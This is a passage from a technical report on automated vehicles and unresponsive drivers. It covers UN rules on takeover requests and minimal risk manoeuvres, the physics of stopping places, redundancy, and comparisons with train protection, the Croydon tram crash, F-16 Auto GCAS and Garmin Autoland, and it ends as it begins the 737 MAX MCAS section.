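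The car can also make the driver's task easier. The regulation requires the system to operate the wipers, demister and lights as needed, so that a driver who looks up can see the road. The manufacturer may give the takeover request priority over other warnings, so that an alert about low washer fluid, for example, doesn't sound at the same time. If nobody responds and the car begins to stop, the signal has to change again, for example to a flashing red steering wheel, so that the driver knows what is happening.

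### Releasing control

Once the driver responds, the car has to determine whether to hand over control. A driver with a hand on the wheel may only be steadying themselves, and one who is looking at the road may not be ready to steer. Deliberate steering or braking is better evidence that the driver intends to drive, though it doesn't show much about whether they have understood the traffic. United Nations rules combine these signs in different ways.

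| What the driver does | Result |
|---|---|
| Uses the off switch while in control of the steering | The system switches off |
| Holds the wheel and steers firmly enough | The system switches off unless it suppresses the input |
| Holds the wheel and overrides the system by braking or accelerating | The system switches off |
| Brakes firmly without holding the wheel | The driver controls the braking, while the system keeps steering and requests a takeover |
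| Takes hold of the wheel during a request or an automatic stop | The system switches off only if it confirms that the driver is attentive |

A driver who turns to reach something on the back seat might knock the wheel with a knee and accidentally override the system. The regulation therefore sets a minimum force and duration for steering to count as an override, and both must vary with how attentive the driver appears. A manufacturer could, for instance, require a longer and firmer push from someone facing backwards. The off switch needs similar protection, such as a double press.

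The system can count the driver as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, if they are looking at the mirrors, or if their head movements are mainly directed towards driving. The manufacturer decides how long this must last and has to justify the choice.

The attention check does not cover a driver who wakes up startled, grabs the wheel and brakes hard. Doing so meets the condition for switching the system off, wherever the driver is looking. The manufacturer can't add a gaze check to this case, because the regulation requires the system to switch off when the driver holds the wheel and overrides the system by braking. The system may weaken or suppress the driver's input only if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision.

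Accepting that gap is reasonable because the driver may have seen a hazard that the car has missed, and a camera fault must not lock the driver out. The regulation's introduction states that the driver can override the system at any time. Requiring proof of attention before every override would prevent some mistaken takeovers, but it would also block some that would have avoided a crash.

**Partial takeover.** A driver may press the brake without touching the wheel. If the system switched off at that moment, nobody would be steering. Under Regulation 157, the driver's braking takes priority and the system continues to steer. A firm enough press on the brake or accelerator triggers a takeover request, as does switching on the indicator. If the driver then does nothing more, the car treats the request like any other and eventually stops.

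Drivers can also be wrong about who is in control, which is called mode confusion. Someone might unknowingly switch the system off by steering around a pothole and then go back to reading a book. To reduce this risk, the car must show that the system has switched off, usually by removing the symbol that showed it was on. It must normally make a sound too, but may omit it if the preceding takeover request included one.

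Because of that exception, the main confirmation of an ordinary handover may be that a symbol disappears and a chime stops, which people can easily miss. A short spoken message such as "you are driving" would make the change clearer, and the regulation does not prevent a manufacturer from adding one.

The regulation also prohibits the car from switching automatically to a lower level of automation. If lane-centring assistance took over as Level 3 ended, the driver might feel the wheel turning by itself and assume that the car was still responsible. The system may gradually reduce its steering corrections while the driver gets used to the wheel, and emergency braking must stay on.

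A driver may respond late, when the car is already braking to a stop. After 4 seconds of braking at 4 m/s², a car that was travelling at 110 km/h has slowed to about 52 km/h. If the driver takes the wheel and looks at the road, the system can switch off and release the brakes. The driver is then moving slowly in a lane where other vehicles may be travelling at 110 km/h, and may need to accelerate instead of completing the stop.

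A designer can make this less dangerous by showing the speed and the reason for the stop, and by easing off the brakes gradually if the driver does not brake. A takeover halfway across a lane marking is harder, since a sudden correction could send the car back towards traffic that is now overtaking it. The rules on ordinary overrides still apply here. The car may delay releasing control only during an emergency manoeuvre to avoid an imminent collision, and only until the danger has passed.

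The car's data recorder has to log each takeover request and its cause, each deactivation, each driver input that the system suppressed and each automatic stop, which can help the manufacturer learn how often these events happen. An automatic stop after a request shows that the driver didn't respond, unless a severe failure triggered the stop. Takeover times are less precise, because each timestamp can be wrong by up to a second. The 2023 text also lists no separate code for a driver who takes control by holding the wheel and looking at the road, which may be a common way to answer a request.

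### How the rules for supervised driving differ

At Level 2, the driver is already responsible for driving, so the car monitors whether they are doing it. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the approval rules for these systems. When a supervised car detects that it has reached a limit, it must notify the driver immediately and withdraw its assistance in a way that the driver can control. It doesn't have to keep driving for 10 seconds. If it detects that it is approaching a limit, it must tell the driver "with appropriate lead time", but the regulation doesn't specify a minimum time.

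The original version, in force since September 2024, requires the car to monitor both the hands and the eyes. Above 10 km/h, a driver who keeps looking away must receive warnings no later than these times:

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do | Distance at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road | 153 m |
| 8 s | Strengthen the warning with sound or a signal the driver can feel | 244 m |
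| 13 s | Tell the driver to take back unassisted control immediately | 397 m |
| 18 s | Begin its response to an unavailable driver | 550 m |

The manufacturer may warn earlier or skip some of the warnings. If the driver lets go of the wheel, the first reminder is due after 5 seconds, or after 10 if the car can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road. The stronger reminder must follow within 10 seconds, and the response to an unavailable driver within another 10. That response must begin within 25 or 30 seconds of the driver letting go, compared with the 55 seconds or more that could pass when a Level 3 driver falls asleep.

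These limits are tighter because a supervised car may depend on the driver at any moment, but they are still too slow for many hazards. The driver in the San Antonio crash had about 12 seconds of clear view. Under this sequence, a driver who looked away throughout those 12 seconds would not yet have received the instruction to take control.

A glance at the road must last at least 0.2 seconds to count as renewed attention, and longer if the situation requires it. The San Antonio driver's final glance lasted exactly 0.2 seconds. However, UNECE also requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short looks away, for example by making the driver look at the road for longer before the count restarts. Looking at the instrument panel does not count as looking at the road.

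If the driver still does not respond, the regulation requires the car to bring itself to a safe stop. On motorways, a car that can propose lane changes or start them itself must also be able to move towards a slower lane or an emergency lane when that is safe. If the car has to stop itself more than once, the driver must lose the use of the system until they restart the car.

Drivers can override a supervised system without ending the assistance. Overriding the steering must take no more than 50 newtons, about the force needed to hold up a 5 kg weight, and the driver's input takes priority while it lasts. The system resumes speed control by itself after the driver presses the accelerator, but after braking it must wait for a separate action. Keeping the assistance on suits a driver who is supervising, but it makes mode confusion more likely in a car that also offers Level 3. The display for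 supervised driving must therefore look clearly different from the one for automated driving.

The introduction to Regulation 171 acknowledges that neither the eye check nor the hand check can show that the driver is thinking about the road. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026), an article from a European road safety group, makes this limitation its main objection to newer versions of the rules, arguing that a driver who looks ahead may still lack the awareness to prevent a crash. The test-track experiments described earlier support this argument.

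The newer rules rely more on the driver's eyes. An amended version of Regulation 171 became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). The proposal for that version, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), allowed systems to start manoeuvres themselves and to skip the reminders to hold the wheel. When the car demands unassisted control, a driver who has let go must first find the wheel.

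In January 2026, a UN working party approved a further-reaching draft and sent it for a vote in June. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that Norway welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring but warned that the wider permission for hands-off driving might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes another draft that would let cars withhold the hands-on reminders at up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads. The working party amended that draft in May and scheduled a vote for November 2026. France had said the provision for motorway-like roads belonged only in the newest version of the regulation.

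China asked at the January meeting whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before amending them again. The chair of the task force replied that each version added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. The chair of the working party said the working party would welcome safety data from every delegation.

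## Reaching a safe state when nobody responds

The minimal risk manoeuvre, the stop that United Nations Regulation 157 requires when nobody answers a takeover request, reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. The remaining risk depends mostly on where the car stops and what is coming up behind it.

### The manoeuvre step by step

If nobody responds within the 10 seconds allowed, the car must choose the stopping place that reduces risk the most, given the traffic, the weather and any failure. United Nations rules list an emergency lane, the hard shoulder, a strip beside the road, the slowest traffic lane and the car's own lane as examples, but don't rank them. If the car can't change lanes, it stops in its own lane. If it can't detect the lane markings, it follows a path that suits the road and the surrounding traffic.

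The car switches on its hazard lights as the manoeuvre begins, then slows down. If it needs to change lanes, it may have to match the speed of the other lane first. It uses the indicator instead of the hazard lights while it moves across, then switches the hazard lights back on. On a narrow shoulder, it may stop with part of the car still in the traffic lane.

The manoeuvre ends when the driver takes over or the car reaches a standstill. At a standstill the system switches off, the hazard lights stay on, and the car must not move again without manual input.

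| What the regulation limits | Value | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest start | 10 s after the request, or at once after a severe failure | 5.4.4.1 |
| Braking | Aim for no more than 4 m/s², except very briefly or after a severe failure | 5.5.2 |
| Top speed of a system that can't change lanes during the manoeuvre | 60 km/h | 5.2.3.1 |
| Braking imposed on a driver approaching in the new lane | Aim for no more than 3.7 m/s² | 5.2.6.7.3.1 |
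| Gap to that driver when moving to a slower lane or the shoulder | At least the distance the car travels in 0.5 s | 5.2.6.7.3.1 |
| Using the system again | Only after restarting the engine | 5.5.5 |

The lane-change limits are looser than in normal driving, where the approaching driver should not have to brake harder than 3 m/s² and the gap must be at least 1 second. If the sensors detect nobody behind, the car must assume that a vehicle is approaching from just beyond their range. In a traffic lane, it must assume this vehicle is travelling 30 km/h above the speed limit, up to a maximum of 160 km/h.

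Paragraph 5.5, which governs the manoeuvre, does not require the car to call for help. A manufacturer should add a call anyway, because a driver who has not responded to 10 seconds of alarms may need an ambulance. The car should call when the manoeuvre begins, so that help is already on its way if the stop goes badly.

The summaries of supplements since the January 2023 text list no changes to these values. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the fourth supplement as restricting only regular lane changes. The regulation's definition of a regular lane change excludes those made during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

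### What a following driver has to do

Suppose the example car can't reach the shoulder and stops in its lane from 110 km/h, braking at 4 m/s²:

stopping time = 30.56 ÷ 4 ≈ 7.6 s

stopping distance = 30.56² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 117 metres

With the 10-second wait, the car stops about 17.6 seconds after the request. Karakaya's (2024) doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, gives about 14 seconds from 60 km/h and 19 seconds from 130 km/h.

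A driver following at the same speed sees brake lights and hazard lights but may see no reason for them. If that driver is 2 seconds behind, the gap is 61 metres. The car in front covers another 117 metres while it brakes. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react uses up 46 metres of this:

61 + 117 − 46 = 132 metres

30.56² ÷ (2 × 132) ≈ 3.5 m/s²

That is firm but manageable braking. The same calculation for other drivers gives the minimum braking they need to avoid a crash:

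| Gap to the car in front | Driver reacts after 1.5 s | Driver reacts after 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s (61 m) | 3.5 m/s² | 5.4 m/s² |
| 1 s (31 m) | 4.6 m/s² | 9.7 m/s² |

The last figure is about the most a car can manage on a dry road, and a loaded lorry can't match it. It is so high because the two vehicles come closest while both are still moving. A manufacturer can help by designing the car to brake more gently than 4 m/s² whenever the road ahead is clear.

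A driver approaching the stationary car at 110 km/h needs about 163 metres to stop, assuming a 1.5-second reaction and braking at 4 m/s², and first has to realise that the car isn't moving. The San Antonio crash happened despite a clear view of about 400 metres.

In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) simulated how the driver behind responds when a remotely driven car loses its connection and brakes to a standstill. They used about 186,000 traffic scenes based on recordings from a straight urban road. Any immediate and substantial braking led to high collision rates. The simulated drivers could brake but not steer around the car, and the researchers say their results don't estimate how often such crashes would happen on real roads.

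None of these works measured how often traffic hits cars that have stopped themselves on a motorway. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) compares the risk of different stopping places, but its risk levels are only illustrative. To quantify these risks, a manufacturer would need breakdown records showing where each vehicle stopped, how long it stood there and whether anything hit it.

### Choosing where to stop

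| Option | What the car needs | Hazard it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Brakes, enough steering to stay in the lane, and a view ahead | Traffic may hit the car from behind, or hit people who get out |
| Stop on the shoulder | Also a view to the side and rear, and the ability to find a clear stretch of shoulder | The car may have to cross traffic, and vehicles then pass close by |
| Drive to the next exit | Nearly all of its normal driving ability, plus a map and the ability to handle the slip road | Another fault may occur on the way, and an ill driver waits longer for help |
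| Continue at reduced speed | Reliable steering, braking and sensing at the lower speed | Faster traffic catches up with the car, and the journey still has to end somewhere |

Karakaya compared the first two options from the viewpoint of other drivers. Thirty-five people drove on a simulated motorway where automated cars met an obstacle. The participants coped best when the automated car stopped on the shoulder and worst when it stopped in its lane. They found it easier to deal with a car that swerved into the faster lane, as if its occupant had taken over, than with one that stopped in its lane.

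If there is a shoulder and the car can detect that it is free, stopping there is usually better than stopping in the lane. The difference is smaller in a traffic jam, because the vehicles behind are slow and may be about to stop anyway. This is probably why the regulation lets a system limited to 60 km/h stop in its lane.

Continuing at a lower speed gives other drivers more time to react than stopping does. Suppose a driver doing 110 km/h first notices the car from 150 metres away. They would reach it in 4.9 seconds if it were stationary, but in 18 seconds if it were doing 80 km/h. Hitting the moving car would also involve only about 7% as much energy, because the energy depends on the square of the speed difference. Karakaya describes a proposal by 11 companies, including Audi, BMW and Intel, for a 130 km/h motorway system that could drop to 80 km/h when it lost some of its capabilities.

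Driving to an exit has the drawback of taking longer: 5 km at 80 km/h takes 225 seconds, about 30 times as long as braking to a standstill in the lane. If the first fault has left the car with only one working brake system, the chance of that system failing before the car stops is also about 30 times higher, assuming it is equally likely to fail at any moment.

Regulation 157 requires the manoeuvre to end in a standstill, but paragraph 5.5 sets no maximum duration. A car that still works properly could therefore cross a bridge with no shoulder and stop beyond it. Leaving at the next exit would be harder, because the slip road may lead to pedestrians and crossing traffic that the system is not designed to handle.

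### When the same fault disables the stop

The car needs much of the same equipment to stop as to drive. That equipment should still work when roadworks trigger the takeover request, but a fault or bad weather that triggers one may also prevent the stop.

| Cause of the request | How it can affect the stop | Possible backup |
|---|---|---|
| Power failure | The car loses steering, braking and computing together | A second battery with separate wiring |
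| Brake fault | The car can't slow down as planned | A second unit that can apply the brakes |
| Steering fault | The car can't stay in its lane or reach the shoulder | A second steering motor |
| Failed rear sensor | The car can't check for traffic before changing lanes | Overlapping sensors, or a stop in the lane |
| Fog or heavy rain | Several sensors lose range at once | A different type of sensor, and an earlier reduction in speed |

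Mercedes-Benz duplicated the braking and steering in Drive Pilot, according to *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of how automated vehicles plan for failures. The review also warns that the switch from one system to the other can fail. For example, if two computers disagree about the car's position, something has to decide which to trust, and a mistake in that decision can defeat both computers.

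The number of backups a car needs depends on what it must do after a fault. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes three responses. A fail-safe system immediately brings the car to a controlled stop, a fail-degraded system can keep driving with restrictions long enough to pull onto the shoulder, and a fail-operational system keeps its full performance.

In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) turn this into a method for choosing parts. They specify what a Level 4 car must still be able to do after each fault, reject any design that falls short, and only then compare costs. They also check each direction around the car separately. A car that has lost its rear view may still have enough sensor coverage to stop in its lane, but not to cross to the shoulder.

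In their example, removing parts alone offered few savings, while moving or combining functions produced more designs that passed the safety check. The best of these cut costs by 5.55%. The data are invented, so the example demonstrates the method but doesn't establish which backups a real car could do without.

Duplicating a part helps less if one event can disable both copies. Suppose each of two brake systems fails in 1 of every 10,000 emergency stops. If their failures are independent, both fail in 1 of every 100 million stops. But if 1% of each system's failures come from a shared cause, such as a software error, both fail in about 1 of every million stops, 100 times as often.

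A third identical brake system would not protect against the shared cause. Kröger and Brettin compare this with nuclear power stations, where engineers found that adding more of the same equipment was not enough to make vital safety systems extremely reliable. The engineers also needed different designs, such as different types of diesel engine for emergency power.

Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, study a car that reaches roadworks it can't handle and continues under the control of a remote driver. If the connection fails in the roadworks, the automated system can't be trusted to stop the car, because it is already outside the conditions it was designed for. They propose a separate system designed solely for minimal risk manoeuvres, and would let the vehicle drive only where that system could carry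 them out.

A backup system that stops the car when nobody responds could be simpler than the main system, and therefore easier to test. It would still need its own view of the road, since a car that brakes without checking its surroundings may stop in front of a lorry. Sharing the main system's cameras would save money, but a camera failure could then disable both systems.

**Sudden faults.** Some faults leave no time for a request to be useful. Suppose the steering fails on a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres and the car carries straight on. With 0.9 metres to spare on each side, it crosses the lane marking after about 42 metres:

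√(2 × 1,000 × 0.9) ≈ 42 metres

At 110 km/h that takes 1.4 seconds, about half the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis. Only a backup that starts steering almost immediately can keep the car in its lane.

The regulation counts loss of power, brake failure and a sudden loss of tyre pressure as severe vehicle failures. It allows for the car no longer meeting all the normal requirements after such a failure, but the car must still try to let the driver take over safely. A single failed sensor counts as severe only if something else is also affecting the system's safety.

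### Drivers who interrupt the stop

Drivers may prevent an automated car from stopping, even when it can do so safely. In two of Karakaya's simulator experiments, the car could deal with an obstacle by itself and told the driver what it was about to do. About 64% of 56 participants intervened in at least one of two such manoeuvres in the first experiment, and about 73% of 36 participants did so in the second. Most of those who intervened wanted to overtake the obstacle rather than stop behind it or on the shoulder.

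In the first experiment, four of these overtaking attempts ended in a crash because participants overlooked traffic coming from behind. Karakaya had disconnected the pedals for half of the participants but, for technical reasons, not the steering wheel. Some of them forced the wheel round against the system and entered the next lane, unable to brake or accelerate. The group with disconnected pedals had more crashes and other dangerous events than the group with full control.

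Partly blocking the driver's controls is therefore a bad compromise. Blocking them completely would require a steering wheel with no mechanical link to the wheels, and would conflict with Regulation 157, which lets the driver override the system. It is better to tell the driver what to do. In the second experiment, a head-up display that recommended an action reduced the share of drivers who tried to overtake through an occupied lane from 70% to 21%.

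Knowing about the automatic stop may also affect how well people take over. Karakaya cites a simulator study by Ichinose and colleagues in which everyone took control within 10 seconds. Among the 14 participants told that the car could stop itself, three crashed, compared with one of the 14 who weren't told. A difference of two crashes could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that it's better not to tell people.

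These participants were awake, so the results provide little evidence about someone who has fainted. But they suggest that a manufacturer should test the automatic stop with people who are free to interfere, as well as with an empty seat.

### Whether stopping makes the car safe

SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition doesn't require the risk remaining after the stop to be acceptable. Brettin, Salem and colleagues therefore use the term "safe state" only for a condition without unreasonable risk. A car stopped in a motorway lane just beyond a blind bend may be in a minimal risk condition but not in a safe state.

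The manoeuvre itself can also cause a crash. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* notes that this may happen when other road users don't behave as the planning software expects. A stop on the shoulder can become more dangerous later, for instance if traffic starts using the shoulder to get round an accident.

The best argument for stopping is that the alternatives are often worse. If the driver is unconscious and the car can no longer steer reliably, carrying on at 110 km/h is hard to justify. That supports an automatic stop as a last resort, but not the use of the system on a road where every available stop is dangerous.

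Kröger and Brettin suggest limiting the operational design domain to places where the manoeuvre would end at an acceptable level of risk, even if the car could drive well elsewhere. This would make the system less useful, because it might not be available on long bridges, in tunnels or on roads without shoulders. Someone would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Gyllenhammar and colleagues, whom they cite, judge that risk by how often cars stop, how dangerous the stopping place is and how quickly someone resolves the situation. A simple calculation combines the three:

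expected crashes = number of stops × (crash risk while slowing + crash risk per minute stationary × minutes stationary)

Suppose cars make 1,000 stops in traffic lanes, each with a 1% risk of a crash while the car slows and a further 0.5% for each minute it stands there. About 30 crashes follow if each car stands for 4 minutes, and about 160 if each stands for 30 minutes. These risks are invented, but they show why a manufacturer should care about what happens after the car stops.

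Regulators may not find out when an automated vehicle stops in a dangerous place. In April 2026, SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the new UN rules for automated driving, pointed out that under the draft, manufacturers would have to report a vehicle that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place. The draft didn't define an unsafe place either.

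### Getting the car moving again

Under Regulation 157, someone has to drive the car away by hand. A driver who has slept through the alarms may wake up and do this, but one who is seriously ill can't. A car with no driver needs help from someone on site or working remotely. A later section covers remote staff.

Kröger and Brettin describe three choices for a car that has stopped: stay where it is, return to traffic, or "limp" to a better place at low speed. The right choice depends on why the car stopped. They list nearly 30 reasons, grouped into faults, limits of the operational design domain, and events the designers did not expect. A car that stopped on the shoulder in heavy rain may be able to leave when the rain ends. One with failing brakes should probably stay on the shoulder, while one stopped in a traffic lane with a minor fault may do better to move slowly onto the shoulder.

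Moving a stopped car also has risks. A remote connection could drop while the car is halfway across a lane, or a damaged car could swerve into faster traffic. Other drivers may have got used to steering around the car and be surprised when it pulls away. Kröger and Brettin conclude that sometimes both staying and moving will be unacceptably dangerous.

Researchers and up to eight knowledgeable participants worked through five of the causes, asking at each step what might go wrong next. In most cases the car could stop itself. In some, it would have kept driving in violation of traffic rules or in conditions it wasn't designed for. Because this was a brainstorming exercise and not a test, it can reveal gaps in a design but not how common they are.

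The rules offer little guidance on what a car should do if its fault remains. The European Union's regulation on fully automated vehicles allows a car to leave its minimal risk condition only after the car's own checks, or a person on board or at a remote site, confirm that the cause is gone. The international standard ISO 23793-1 requires human involvement before the car resumes its journey. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed instructions for a fault that remains, and argue that regulators should specify what happens next.

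Even an alert driver in a working car can have trouble rejoining a motorway after stopping. In Karakaya's experiments, most drivers who had come to a standstill pulled out around the obstacle at low speed, even though they could have used the shoulder to pass it. At an acceleration of 2 m/s², a car needs 15.3 seconds and 233 metres to reach 110 km/h. A vehicle approaching at that speed covers 467 metres in the same time, so it must be at least 233 metres behind when the car starts accelerating to avoid having to brake.

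Merging is much easier if the driver accelerates on the shoulder first. If the driver reaches 80 km/h before merging, an approaching vehicle gains only about 17 metres before the speeds match, though the driver still needs a safe gap beyond that. Reaching 80 km/h takes about 123 metres of clear shoulder. The car in the earlier roadworks example stops 50 metres before the first cone, so it can reach only about 51 km/h. To leave room for a safer restart, the designer would have to move both the stop and the takeover request at least 73 metres further back.

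## Protecting trains and aircraft when the operator does not act

Traffic can hit a car that stops itself on a motorway. A train on a signalled line is usually safe once it stops, while an aircraft can't stop in flight, so rail and aviation engineers have dealt with unresponsive operators differently. Some of their systems intervene without waiting for a person to respond. The safety analysis for one Boeing 737 MAX system relied on pilots responding immediately, and US investigators challenged that assumption after two crashes.

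### Checking the driver or checking the speed

The simplest protection on a train is the dead man's handle, a lever or pedal that the driver has to keep pressed. If the driver collapses and lets go, the brakes come on. On trams in Croydon, south London, an alarm sounds for 4 seconds first, so a driver who has only shifted their grip can press the handle again.

A vigilance device is meant to detect a driver who is still holding the handle but has stopped paying attention. It requires a new action at intervals, such as pressing a button, and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. Repeated responses are better evidence of alertness than steady pressure on the handle. But the driver can lose attention between prompts, and pressing the button can become a habit, much as some Tesla drivers learned to nudge the steering wheel.

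Automatic train protection compares the train's speed and position with the limits ahead and brakes when the remaining distance gets too short, whatever the driver's condition. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) explains how the European Train Control System (ETCS) does this. The onboard computer works backwards from the place where the train must stop, predicting how the train's speed would fall under emergency braking. This prediction is called a braking curve.

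In the agency's example, a high-speed train is travelling at 300 km/h and the driver does nothing:

| Point the train reaches | What the system does | Time to the next point | Distance to the next point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indication | Invites the driver to brake | 9 s | 750 m |
| Permitted speed limit | Treats the train as too fast, then sounds a warning | 4 s | 333 m |
| Emergency brake intervention | Applies the emergency brakes | – | 6,430 m to the stopping point |

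A driver who brakes promptly after the indication does not hear the warning. Some trains also apply their normal brakes automatically before the point where emergency braking would begin, because frequent emergency braking damages the train and the track.

The driver's 13 seconds take up only 14% of the total distance of 7,513 metres. Much of the rest is a safety margin, because the calculation uses the braking that the train can guarantee instead of its normal performance:

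guaranteed braking = normal emergency braking × dry-rail factor × wet-rail factor

The dry-rail factor in the example is about 0.8, a value at which the brakes should fall short in only one in a billion emergency stops on dry rails. Multiplying it by the wet-rail factor of 0.893 means the system assumes a little over 70% of the train's normal emergency braking. The system also allows for a downhill slope, an error in the measured speed and the 2.5 seconds that the brakes take to build up force. Separately, the onboard equipment may fail to command the brakes at most once in a billion hours.

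Freight train drivers get more time between the indication and the permitted speed limit, 15.3 or 19.7 seconds in the examples, because their trains' brakes act more slowly. The system does not adjust this time for differences between drivers. A high-speed train driver is already in control and only has to brake, but still gets 3 seconds more than the minimum that United Nations rules give a car user who may be reading.

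Some older automatic braking systems react only when a train passes a red signal, which the European Railway Agency compares to a parachute that opens too close to the ground.

### A driver who kept hold of the handle

UK tramways had no such protection in 2016. Drivers drove by sight, like motorists, and signs at the start of each restriction showed the speed limit.

Before dawn on 9 November 2016, a tram left the tunnels near Sandilands junction in Croydon at 78 km/h. It entered a curve with a 20 km/h limit at 73 km/h and overturned. Seven of the 69 passengers died and 61 were injured. According to the UK Rail Accident Investigation Branch's report, *Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon* (2017), the tram would have overturned at any speed above 49 km/h.

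The driver had needed to do very little for about 49 seconds, the longest such stretch on the tramway. RAIB concluded that he had most likely lost awareness of the driving task, and had possibly fallen into a microsleep (a brief, unintentional sleep). A vigilance device set to prompt him once a minute could have let that whole stretch pass without prompting him.

Investigators tested the dead man's handle after the accident and found that it worked. They concluded that the driver had kept it pressed even though he was no longer aware of what he was doing. The weight of a person's arm can be enough to keep such a handle pressed. The tramway later specified a holding force of 5.5 to 8.5 newtons, roughly the weight of 560 to 870 grams.

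RAIB lists earlier train accidents involving the same weakness. At Waterfall in Australia in 2003, a driver apparently had a heart attack and the weight of his legs held the pedal down. In the Bronx in New York in 2013, a driver reportedly fell asleep, and investigators found that the safety device worked correctly.

The Croydon driver had taken the curve at least 693 times since the start of 2015. RAIB checked 88,292 passes by all drivers over almost two years and found only two at dangerous speeds. One was the accident, and the other was nine days earlier, when a different driver mistook his position in the tunnel and entered the curve at more than 45 km/h.

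Two dangerous passes in 88,292 is about one in 44,000, which is very reliable for a person. But trams took this curve about 120 times a day, so that means roughly one dangerous approach a year. Two events are too few to establish a rate. Some drivers also told RAIB they had braked heavily there without reporting it, so the count omits near failures.

The curve begins less than 100 metres after the tunnels, so a driver who regained awareness at the exit would have had under 5 seconds before reaching it. An automatic system could still have helped there. Over 100 metres, the tram would have needed to brake at about 2.2 m/s² to slow to the 20 km/h limit, but only about 1.4 m/s² to slow below the speed at which it would overturn.

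RAIB recommended automatic braking and systems that monitor drivers' alertness. In 2023, a court fined Transport for London and the tram operator a total of £14 million after they pleaded guilty to health and safety offences, according to *Sandilands tram incident*, a page from the rail regulator ORR.

### Pulling up at the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in another task or unconscious from high g-forces. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) reports that these accidents accounted for a quarter of the fighter aircraft the US Air Force lost over 40 years.

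The Air Force first tried warnings. A warning had to come early enough for the pilot to react, so it often sounded when there was no real danger, and pilots learned to ignore it. Some pilots missed warnings because they were overloaded or unconscious. Extra training didn't prevent the accidents either.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies the aircraft away from the ground. It uses satellite positioning to place the aircraft on a stored terrain map, then reduces the land ahead to a profile of its highest points. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at 5 g. When any part of that path touches the profile, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

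The timing comes partly from test flights in which pilots dived towards the ground at many angles. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The designers set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain. A pilot who was conscious and knew where the ground was would already have pulled up, so the system can infer non-response from the flight path without monitoring the pilot.

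Acting late also keeps the system from interrupting pilots who are deliberately flying low. Griffin and colleagues give its three requirements in order of priority:

1. Do not cause an accident.
2. Do not stop the pilot from carrying out the mission.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

If preventing a collision would conflict with either of the first two requirements, the system stays inactive. Avoiding interference takes priority over preventing collisions because the system can't prevent them once the pilot has switched it off. The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that pilots switch off systems that keep interrupting them.

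A student F-16 pilot lost consciousness, and his aircraft dived from 12,320 feet to 8,760 feet (about 3,760 to 2,670 metres) in just under four seconds. His instructor twice called on him to recover, and Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up during the third call, according to an account quoted by the military aviation site Fighter Sweep. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reports that this was considered the fourth confirmed save.

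*Auto GCAS*, a page from F-16 manufacturer Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both pages are undated and appear to be several years old, so the current total may be higher. These counts also don't show how often the system acted unnecessarily or failed to act.

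Auto GCAS only gets the aircraft away from the ground, so someone still has to fly it home. The student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder himself. Aviation Today (2018) reported that Boeing and Airbus said they had no plans for a similar system on airliners in the near future.

### Landing without a pilot

The avionics company Garmin introduced Autoland for smaller aircraft in 2019. *King Air autolands in Colorado*, a summary by skybrian (2025) of an article from the pilots' association AOPA, says the system activates automatically if the pilot becomes unresponsive, for example from lack of oxygen, then takes full control and lands the aircraft.

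Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, when it landed a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air near Denver. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, corrected early reports that the pilot was incapacitated. Two pilots were on board, without passengers. As they climbed through 23,000 feet (7,000 metres), the cabin suddenly lost pressure and they put on oxygen masks. An emergency descent mode activated automatically, and the pilots let Autoland take over, according to Gate Checked's *Garmin System Autolands King Air Following Pressurization Issue* (2025).

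AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that the crew regarded using Autoland as a "conservative judgment" and that, contrary to the automated messages, they were not incapacitated. The landing is therefore good evidence that Autoland can land an aircraft in a real emergency, but not that it can detect an unconscious pilot.

It also shows why a manufacturer should be careful about counting non-responses. These pilots had decided to leave the landing to the automation, so they didn't intervene. If a driver made the same kind of decision, the car's data recorder could log it as a failure to answer a takeover request, and the manufacturer would have to talk to the driver to tell the difference.

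### The 737 MAX and the assumption of an immediate response

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled at some speeds when its nose was high. Boeing compensated partly with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

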